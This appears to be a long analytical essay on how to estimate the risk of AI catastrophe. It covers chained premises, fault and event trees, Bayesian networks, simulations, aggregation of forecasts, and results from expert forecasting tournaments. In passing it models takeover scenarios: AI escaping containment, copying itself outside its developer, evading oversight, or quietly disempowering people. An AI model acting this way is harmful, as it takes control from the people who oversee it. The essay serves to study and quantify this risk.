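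The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith tried to make his figures consistent across the versions and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Anyone who already has 5% in mind can find three numbers that produce it. A better test would be to give the short version to people who had never seen the long one.

He also restated the argument in positive terms, with premises such as "it won't be possible to build APS systems", in case people feel that being sceptical means giving any claim a low probability. That version gives a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares points out that it can't reveal the multiple-stage fallacy. Humanity is safe if any one of the positive premises holds, so the 95% is 1 minus the product of the original premises' probabilities.

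Carlsmith doubted that catastrophes that bypass a premise made up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If they made up exactly half, his total would double to about 10%. Including them therefore can't close much of the gap with Soares either, unless Carlsmith badly underestimated their share.

His main reply is that leaving an argument whole can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to go wrong. He gave Soares the example of someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, get hit by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone assessing that prediction should split it up. If a common cause links the steps, he would make that cause a separate premise. In Silver's case it might have been "Trump is a very effective campaigner". For AI he suggested very rapid progress, or general incompetence in how the world deals with problems. He also told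 Soares he was considering raising his figure for premise 5, since a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may be much closer to one in which humans lose control than he had assumed.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, made the same complaint about a more recent estimate. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog had put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%, using five steps:

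| What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% |
| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% |
| People don't shut the systems down after a near miss | 40% |
| The systems are able to defeat humanity | 80% |

The blogger knew about the fallacy and replied that each figure was already conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. Harms answered that intending to account for this doesn't guarantee doing it successfully. The blogger had also defended the estimate by taking an "outside view" of each step, a general sense that controversial claims are uncertain. Harms showed that this approach can also produce an estimate that is too high. If somebody splits the next century into years and judges 99% a sensible chance of surviving AI in each, the chance of catastrophe over the century comes out at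 63%.

Harms makes a good case against the third row of the table. If ordinary training fails, a likely reason is that alignment is hard, which would make better methods more likely to fail too. Yet the blogger gave each failure a 30% probability. Raising the second to 60% would double the total to 5.2%.

### Experiments on unpacking

Psychologists use "unpacking" to mean replacing a description of an event with a list of its parts. Their experiments suggest that the direction of the bias depends on whether the parts are alternatives or steps.

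Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people why a car might fail to start. Some saw a diagram with six groups of causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus a branch for "all other problems". Others saw the same diagram with three of the six groups removed. Judging by the answers of people who saw the full diagram, those who saw the short one should have given "other" about 47%, to cover the missing causes as well. They gave it only 14%, so they mostly overlooked the causes they weren't shown.

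Listing the ways an event could happen also makes the event seem more likely. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler reported that Stanford students estimated, on average, that 32% of American deaths had unnatural causes. When students judged accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately, their estimates added up to 53%. The true share was under 10%, so in this case splitting the category increased the error.

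When several steps must all happen, people tend to overrate the chance of the whole chain if they judge it as a single story. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a 1982 study of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second group's estimate was about three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%), although a suspension with an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension of any kind. The invasion made the story feel more plausible because it gave a reason for the suspension.

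For a risk such as AI catastrophe, then, a long list of possible routes will tend to raise the estimate, and so will a vivid scenario told in one piece. Splitting the scenario into steps corrects for its vividness, but it can push the estimate below the truth if people choose middling probabilities for every step. We can't tell from the experiments how large either effect would be for AI, because they used familiar or fairly simple events and nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe.

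### Four survival stories

A forecaster can also start by asking how humanity would survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
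- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They treat the four as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. If t, c, a and o are the chances that each layer works, given that all the earlier ones have failed, then

P(doom) = (1−t)(1−c)(1−a)(1−o).

"Doom" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover a future in which AI governs but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom. The period is a few thousand years, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's for 2070. Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary forecasters:

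| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist gives each layer one-ninth the chance of working that the strong optimist does, but gets a chance of doom 6,561 times as high. The paper also considers a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, which makes the chance of doom 32% to 81% (the paper has 24% for the lower end, but 0.75^4 is 32%).

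Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because they see a serious obstacle to every layer. AI has improved steadily with more computing power, which counts against a technical plateau. A ban needs worldwide agreement among competitors who all want the benefits of AI. AI systems may compete with humans for resources, and oversight has to become more reliable as the systems grow more powerful. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that a technical plateau or a ban will prevent catastrophe must still give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of preventing it if those fail, to keep the risk at or below 5%.

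The obstacle to alignment is the most disputed. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that a conflict of goals needn't end in destruction. Countries put their own citizens first and often come into conflict with other people, but that alone doesn't give us much reason to expect them to destroy humanity. He thinks Cappelen and colleagues need to explain how a conflict with AI would get that far. This criticism is fair, and it could matter a lot to the total. If the pessimist in the table accepted a 90% chance of alignment and changed nothing else, P(doom) would fall from 66% to about 7%, which is still above 5%.

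Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, writes that the paper reverses the usual reasoning, because it starts from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways out. This does mean that an optimist has to name a layer and defend it. But the probability of doom is still the product of several failure probabilities. A forecaster who gives every layer a 50% chance of failing gets a 6.25% probability of doom, and adding a fifth layer at 50% would halve that. The unpacking experiments suggest two further, opposing biases. Naming four ways to survive probably makes survival seem more likely, while people may overlook any way to survive that isn't among the four. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding an "other" layer to address the second bias.

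### Survival as a chain of steps

Soares wants a more thorough reversal. He thinks that catastrophe is what happens by default, and that survival is the outcome for which many things have to go right. To show what such an argument would look like, he listed three things humanity might need in order to reach 2070 alive, with probabilities that a cautious person might choose:

- at least 20 years to prepare (50%);
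- an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy (75%);
- a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%).

These multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares said that these weren't his own numbers. He used them to argue that the tendency to choose middling probabilities makes catastrophe look likely in this version and unlikely in Carlsmith's.

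Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three. People might survive with less than 20 years, and a fairly mediocre group of researchers might solve an easy problem. The calculation assigns those futures zero probability. This is the kind of omission that Arbital warns about, but the calculation leaves out ways to survive, where Silver left out ways for Trump to win, so here the omission raises the estimate of catastrophe instead of lowering it.

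Lifland raised a related objection in his review of Carlsmith's report. He thinks people should approach AI as players often approach a strategy board game, by aiming for a position from which they can expect to win. They should ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers it. Safety requires every developer, including later ones, to avoid deploying such a system, whereas Carlsmith's premises can lead readers to picture one system, or one group of systems, going wrong. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

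Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state matters. But he objected to asking more broadly about reaching a very good future, because that would bring in misuse of AI, disappointing but not catastrophic outcomes, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland's version is most useful when the target is narrow, such as "no developer deploys a system that takes control from humanity before 2070".

### Making the two estimates agree

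For a given outcome, period and set of conditions, the chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it must add up to 100%. It makes no difference which of them the forecaster splits into steps. A complete estimate of catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = P(all the listed steps happen) + P(catastrophe by a route that skips a step).

A complete estimate of survival is

P(survival) = P(all needs met) × P(survival | all needs met) + P(some need unmet) × P(survival | some need unmet).

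The two results should add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one number is wrong or the forecaster has left out a route.

Suppose someone accepts both Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the 22.5% for survival in Soares's example as answers to the same question. The two should total 100%, but they add up to only 27.5%. To keep the 5%, she must believe that humanity has about a 94% chance of surviving even when it lacks one or more of the three things on the list, which would mean that it hardly needs them. To keep the 22.5%, she must either raise Carlsmith's six premises to about 96% each or find very likely ways for catastrophe to happen without all six being true. She may well settle somewhere in between. If she gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving without everything on the list, survival comes to 61% and catastrophe to 39%, which would require a probability of about 85% for each of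 the six premises.

The equations can't tell her which of these to choose. They do replace a vague worry about the method with a question about the world, such as how likely humanity is to survive if it has less than 20 years to prepare. An analyst can run the check in five steps:

1. Fix the outcome, the period and the conditions, and use the same ones throughout.
2. List the steps to catastrophe. Estimate each one while imagining a world in which the earlier steps have already happened, then add the chance of catastrophe by other routes.
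3. List what humanity needs in order to survive, and estimate that chain in the same way. Do this without looking at the first answer, or ask someone else to do it. Add the chance of surviving without everything on the list.
4. Add the two totals. If they come to much less than 100%, look for omitted routes and for later steps with probabilities that are too low. If they come to much more, look for futures counted twice and for probabilities that are too high.
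5. Revise the numbers with the weakest reasons behind them until the totals agree, and record each change. If the reasons don't favour either side, report the range between the two estimates.

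## Modelling several routes, linked steps and uncertain inputs

Carlsmith's chain has only one path, so it leaves out catastrophes that skip any of his premises. A chain also can't show that two steps share a cause, or that the analyst thinks a probability could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

Nuclear engineers faced these problems decades earlier, because a reactor can fail in many ways and one power cut can disable several safety systems at once. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. AI risk modellers have borrowed both methods and a later one, Bayesian networks.

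### Fault trees: backwards from the catastrophe

To build a fault tree, the analyst starts with the catastrophe and works backwards, asking at each level what could have caused the event above. Gates join the causes to their effect. Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities as in a chain. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the analyst uses the rule for separate routes.

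Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and then causes a global catastrophe. Near the top are six conditions that must all hold:

- an AI can become superintelligent by improving itself;
- people build a "seed" AI that is able to start the process;
- containment fails;
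- people's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

Unlike a chain, the tree includes alternative routes at its lower levels. People might build the seed AI from a new design, by copying a whole human brain into software, or in some other way. Copying a brain takes three steps: scanning it, translating the scan into a digital form and running the result.

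Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought many would need much more research. They were also unsure of some of the gates. For example, they listed four precautions that developers could build in before launch: safe goals, goals that stay stable as the AI improves itself, openness to correction along the way, and anything else that might help. If any one of these is enough to keep the AI's goals safe, the goals are unsafe only when all four fail, which makes an AND gate. If developers need all four, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, which makes an OR gate. Barrett and Baum labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each version a probability.

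The choice of gate can greatly change the estimate. If each of the four precautions has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is 6% with the AND gate and 94% with the OR gate. An analyst who kept the AND gate would have to raise all four probabilities from 50% to about 98% to reach 94%.

The choice between AND and OR is easy to get wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the barriers around the finished superintelligence fail, but then explain this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* getting past the barriers. They probably meant AND, since an AI that has improved itself but can't get out is still contained. If each safeguard independently has a 30% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 51% with OR and 9% with AND.

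### Event trees: forwards from a trigger

An event tree starts with a trigger and branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail. For example, an AI system might copy itself to computers outside the company that made it. In this example, which uses invented figures, the company has an 80% chance of finding and deleting the copy in time. If it fails, governments have a 70% chance of shutting the copy down. The probability that the company ends the incident is therefore 80%, the probability that governments do is 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%, and the probability that nobody does is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. These add up to 100% because each incident follows exactly one path.

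An event tree that starts with a disaster leaves out any future in which people lose control without one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, include both kinds of future. If C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI and E is an existential outcome, then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C),

where Q is the chance that humanity, given C, still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The last term covers, for example, institutions that hand more and more decisions to AI until people can no longer take them back. The paper gives no figures. With a 10% chance of C, a 70% chance of avoiding the worst if it happens, and a 2% chance of losing control without any such catastrophe, the total is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.02 = 5%.

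Carlsmith's fourth premise is hard to apply to the last term, because it requires AI to do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars before humans lose control. Participants in a workshop on a software version of his argument thought this requirement fitted poorly with a quiet coup, or with a trusted system that gains power by entirely legal means.

Q can mislead anyone who uses it to judge a safety measure. A measure that mostly prevents catastrophes people would have recovered from might cut P(C) from 10% to 5%, and the chance of an existential outcome through C from 3% to 2.5%. Q would then fall from 70% to 50%, although the world had become safer. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend comparing the joint probabilities, here 3% and 2.5%.

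### Counting every route once

In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, published a tree that they call a map of the doom debate. Sean Herrington led the project. Each question in the tree divides the possible futures into two groups that exclude each other:

- Does AI make an existential catastrophe more likely?
- If so, does most of the danger come from one dominant AI or from several?
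- If it comes from one, does that AI have an internal model of the catastrophe?
- If it does, does it expect its own actions to cause one?

On the team's website, users enter a probability for each group and a chance of catastrophe within it. The overall risk is found by multiplying the two numbers for each group and adding the results. For example, someone might give a 10% probability to AI adding no danger, 50% to several AIs being the main danger, and 40% to a single AI being the main danger. If the chances of catastrophe within those groups are 1%, 10% and 20%, the overall risk is 0.1% + 5% + 8% = 13.1%.

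The team describes the branches as both independent and mutually exclusive. Exclusive branches can't be independent in the mathematical sense, because if one is true, any other must be false. Users can add the products because the branches are exclusive. The branches sort worlds rather than causes of death, so the total for the AI branch isn't quite the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. If an asteroid killed everyone in a world where AI had raised the overall danger, that catastrophe would count under the AI branch.

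One reader objected that it hardly matters whether the AI has a model of the catastrophe, and that the tree omits how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment methods will keep working, and how governments will respond. This is a good objection, because a tree can count every future exactly once and still divide them in a way that doesn't help anyone estimate the probabilities.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Critch and Tsimerman sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five categories, and state that any such event falls into at least one. An analyst can check her list of routes against these categories. If one has no matching branch in her tree, she has missed a route.

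"At least one" allows an event to fall into two categories, so the taxonomy's categories can overlap. She can prevent double counting with a fixed rule, such as assigning each event to the first category on the list that fits. She also has to check separately for disempowerment that people survive, which the taxonomy doesn't cover.

Leaving out a route can only lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues report that many current models may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. Such a model can still help compare safety measures, but a low estimate from it is weak evidence that a system is safe.

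### Steps that share a cause

Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For instance, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware escape detection.

Bayesian networks are designed to model such links. A network's diagram has a box for each uncertain fact and an arrow from one box to another if the first fact directly affects the second. Each box has a table giving the probability of its fact for every combination of values of the facts with arrows to it.

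A small network might have one box for whether alignment is hard or easy, with arrows to three steps that must all happen for a catastrophe. Hard and easy are equally likely. If alignment is hard, each step has a probability of 0.9, and if it is easy, 0.1. Each step therefore has an average probability of 0.5, and someone who multiplies the averages gets 0.5^3 = 12.5%. But the correct answer is the average over the two cases:

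0.5 × 0.9^3 + 0.5 × 0.1^3 = 0.3645 + 0.0005 = 36.5%.

Multiplying the three steps' average probabilities repeats the multiple-stage fallacy. If the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, which makes the other two steps more likely. With a network, software adjusts for this.

If the three events are separate routes to catastrophe instead of steps on one route, the shared cause lowers the risk. Treating the routes as independent gives 1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5%, but the true figure is 63.5%, because the three events tend to happen together or not at all. A link between steps can also lower the risk. If an AI disaster frightens governments into acting, it makes the next step towards catastrophe less likely.

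Networks quickly become laborious to fill in. A box with three yes-or-no causes needs a table of eight rows, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Checking which inputs are linked also takes work, since five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45. The arrows can't form a loop, so an ordinary network can't represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. The modeller can represent this by repeating the boxes for each period, but then needs even more probabilities.

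One researcher built a full network for a 2022 essay contest on AI risk run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder. Using mostly published estimates, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1.7% by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100. His uncertainty was large, at about 1.3 percentage points either way for 2070 and 4.3 for 2100.

### Steps that vary independently

The three steps behave very differently if they don't share a cause. Suppose each one depends on its own unanswered question, and has an equal chance of being likely (0.9) or unlikely (0.1) whatever the others are. That makes eight equally likely combinations. To see what they imply, imagine 8,000 planets like Earth, 1,000 for each combination:

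| Steps with probability 0.9 | Planets | Risk on each | Planets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,000 | 72.9% | 729 |
| Two | 3,000 | 8.1% | 243 |
| One | 3,000 | 0.9% | 27 |
| None | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

In total, 1,000 of the 8,000 planets are lost, so the mean risk is 12.5%, the same as multiplying the averages gives. But half of the planets have a risk below 1%, and nearly three quarters of the lost planets are among the most dangerous eighth.

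An analyst can list eight combinations by hand. With six premises and dozens of possible values for each, she would use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input, with likelier values picked more often, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the answer is. If the inputs are linked, the computer has to pick their values together, because picking them separately treats them as independent, even if the analyst didn't intend that.

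### Froolow's "Dissolving AI Risk"

A health economist who writes as Froolow entered the essay "Dissolving AI Risk" in the 2022 contest. He took his method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had applied it to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy that seems likely to contain many.

Froolow asked readers of websites where people discuss AI risk to assign probabilities to a version of Carlsmith's premises, and got 42 responses. In each of 5,000 runs, his simulation picked one person's answer to each question at random and multiplied the answers together. The mean result was about 9.6%, but slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. He gave 1.6% as his best single summary of the community's view, using the geometric mean of odds. He concluded that the risk from out-of-control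 AI is more likely than not under 3%, and that people who worry about AI had been overestimating it.

He is right that low results are common and that a few high ones account for most of the mean. A single step at 10% cuts the product of the other steps to a tenth, and no other step can make up for that, because even a step at 100% only leaves the product unchanged.

But decisions depend on the mean. A government that doesn't know which of the 8,000 planets it is on has a 1 in 8 chance of being on one that is lost, even though the typical planet is fairly safe. The Fermi paradox is different because it concerns the probability that the galaxy contains no other civilisations. That probability depends on how many of the simulated galaxies are empty, so a few very crowded ones can raise the mean number of civilisations without affecting it. In the AI case, each result is already a probability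 of catastrophe, so averaging the results gives the overall chance.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) made this argument with a model that runs in a web browser. Users can set Carlsmith's six probabilities with sliders or load his reviewers' figures. They can also give some weight to broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom. The MTAIR team started with Carlsmith's 5% and made all six inputs steadily more uncertain. The median result fell to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed.

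They also noticed that the effect reverses if the argument is about survival. If the three steps in the table are instead things humanity needs to survive, the mean risk of catastrophe is 87.5%, and half of the planets have a risk above 99%. Extra uncertainty can't make the world both safer and more dangerous, so the shift in the median has to come from how the analyst framed the argument.

Froolow's simulation has another problem, which does affect the mean. It mixes different people's answers, so it ignores that some people were optimistic or pessimistic at every step. To illustrate this, a commenter imagined two forecasters. Aida gives each of six steps a 10% probability, and Bjorn gives each 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we mix their answers at random, the average falls to 2.6%.

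In the discussion below the essay, Froolow reported that keeping each respondent's answers together raises the mean from 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. Unanswered questions may account for some of the increase. He didn't think the difference was large enough to undermine the method, given that the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. But it matters to anyone who needs the mean, because mixing different respondents' answers lowers it by nearly half.

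His practical advice, which doesn't depend on the 1.6%, was that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, instead of preparing for a middling risk that may not exist. Giving up a great deal to slow AI down is probably right if the risk is 73%, but probably not if it is 0.1%.

### Three ways to average a group's estimates

The choice of average also matters when an analyst combines the final estimates of several people. The mean is the sum of their probabilities divided by the number of people, and the median is the middle probability. To find the geometric mean of odds, she converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25. She then multiplies the odds of all n people, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

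The three averages can be far apart. Here is a group of five forecasters, followed by the same group with one forecast changed:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% | 15.4% | 5% | 2.7% |
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% | 15.6% | 5% | 6.6% |
| 0.01%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 90% | 21.4% | 5% | 3.9% |

The mean is the right choice if the forecasts represent rival accounts of the world, one of which is true. If there is a one in five chance that the person who said 60% has the right account, that alone contributes 12 percentage points to the risk. The mean barely depends on whether a very low forecast is 0.01% or 1%, since a difference that small has little effect on expected losses.

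The median is a good way to report what a typical member of a group believes because one careless or joking answer can't move it far, but that also makes it a poor guide to expected losses. In the table, the median stays at 5% whether the most worried person says 60% or 90%.

The geometric mean of odds makes most sense for forecasters of similar skill who have each seen different evidence about the same question. With this method, if a discovery doubles everyone's odds, the group's odds double too, which isn't generally true of the mean. The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla recommends it as the default, partly because it did better than the mean and the median in two large tests on real forecasts, but he recommends the mean for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

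Its weakness is that it depends heavily on tiny probabilities, which people are bad at judging. Changing the lowest forecast in the table from 0.01% to 1% more than doubles the result. A forecast of exactly zero would make the group's combined estimate zero, and Froolow had to change answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% before he could use the method.

People who disagree about AI risk mostly disagree about how the world works, for example whether alignment is hard. Their estimates are therefore more like rival models than separate pieces of evidence, which is a reason to use the mean when making decisions. But the mean gives everyone equal weight, and one very worried person can account for most of it. Publishing the individual estimates beside the mean lets readers see when that has happened.

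### Using more than one model

Adding detail to a model doesn't always improve its estimate. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, mainly about AI-assisted attacks and some kinds of loss of control. Participants doubted that very detailed models were worth building with the data now available, because the results can depend heavily on inputs that are little more than guesses. Modelling the links between inputs can even make the estimate worse if the strength of each link is very uncertain.

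Many of them expected the field to need several simpler models. If models with different structures give similar answers, we can be more confident in the result, and if they don't, comparing them shows which assumptions matter. Even if two models give different estimates of the damage, the same safety measure might prevent the most damage in both, which may be enough to make a decision. Weather forecasters average several models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. We can't weight models of AI catastrophe this way, because none has a record of predicting one.

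Agreement between models is much weaker evidence if they have the same structure. When Froolow searched two forums for risk models with enough detail to reproduce, he found eleven. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten were reviews of it with new probabilities for his six premises. The MTAIR software uses those premises too. If they leave out an important route to catastrophe, all these estimates leave it out, and averaging them won't correct the omission.

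## Collecting probabilities from experts and forecasters

Froolow's simulation used the answers of 42 people who happened to read the websites where he posted his questions. A different 42 might have given a very different mean. Other researchers use elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people. They decide beforehand whom to ask, how to word the questions and how to reward careful answers. The medians they report still range from under 1% to 70%, and a good part of that variation comes from differences in who answered and what the question covered.

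### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other risks. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in team discussions. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good ones.

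It's hard to pay people for accurate forecasts about 2100, because nobody can check them for decades. For every date after 2030 the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted best got the highest scores. These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
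|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century, at 4%.

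Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, so their medians are imprecise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' median of 3%, and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. These intervals account only for chance variation in who was sampled, not for the possibility that the whole group is wrong or that the institute recruited an unusual kind of expert.

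The choice of participants may well have affected the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction risk. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers point out that about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has funded and promoted work on AI risk for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). One reader suspected that an expert who will spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is probably more open than most to unusual ideas, and so more likely to take AI extinction seriously. This seems to me a plausible explanation for part of the gap, but nobody has tested it.

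The organisers hoped that the two groups would persuade each other, but they mostly didn't, even though the institute paid people for being persuasive. This was true even of the most active participants. It could mean that the disagreement runs very deep, or just that the format was bad. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies to written comments and forgetting the subject by the time they came. Another wanted to explore people's assumptions in calls, which the tournament didn't offer.

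Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for the AI experts as a whole. This is a reason to prefer the lower figures if people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting events. But the superforecasters' advantage in this scoring came from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they may have scored well because they already knew each other's opinions.

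### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its results, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are embarrassing for both groups on AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
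|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages are 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the experts. Both groups greatly overestimated progress on hydrogen made with renewable electricity and on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so neither was skeptical of new technology in general.

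Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups beat educated members of the public by a wide margin, but didn't beat simple rules that predict either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The questions suited those rules, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal.

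The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of risk by 2100. So the superforecasters' good record on short-term questions gives us little reason to prefer their 0.38% to the experts' 3%, and the experts' more accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks aren't decisive evidence for the 3%.

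Correcting for underrated AI progress should still raise the risk estimates, and a questionnaire that participants filled in after the tournament gives some idea of how much. In it, they estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. AGI here meant AI that can cheaply replace human labour, or that transforms the world as much as such AI would. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for their ordinary forecast of extinction from AI. For the 20 or so AI experts, it was 6%, compared with 2%.

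A superforecaster who became certain that AGI was coming would therefore still have given a much lower probability of catastrophe than the experts. On these figures, expectations of faster progress explain some of the gap but not most of it. They could explain more, because "by 2070" includes worlds in which people have decades to prepare.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to the same group in regular waves. At its launch in 2025, the panel had more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, staff of AI companies, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered catastrophes.

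Panellists gave the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, with the same 10% threshold as in the tournament. They answered for two different worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
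|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the month before ChatGPT came out, the tournament's AI experts gave nearly the same event an unconditional 12% probability by 2100. The new panel's median is lower, at 10%, even though it assumes that AI overtakes the best humans by 2030. The drop probably reflects a change in who was asked rather than a change in expert opinion, because LEAP draws on a much wider set of professions and four years of very fast progress are unlikely to have reassured the experts.

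Both figures count only deaths, so they leave out disempowerment that people survive. The median expert also gave roughly a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

### From two scenarios to one probability

A planner who doesn't know how fast AI will progress needs a single figure. The scenarios exclude each other, so she can combine them as users of the doom-debate map do, with each scenario's probability as its weight. With C for a catastrophe by 2100,

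P(C) = P(slow) × P(C|slow) + P(moderate) × P(C|moderate) + P(rapid) × P(C|rapid).

The moderate scenario is needed because plenty of futures lie between the other two. Suppose its risk is 5%, a figure chosen here for illustration. The experts' 2% and 10% then combine as follows:

| Weight on slow | Weight on moderate | Weight on rapid | Chance of catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 3.7% |
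| 30% | 40% | 30% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 7.7% |

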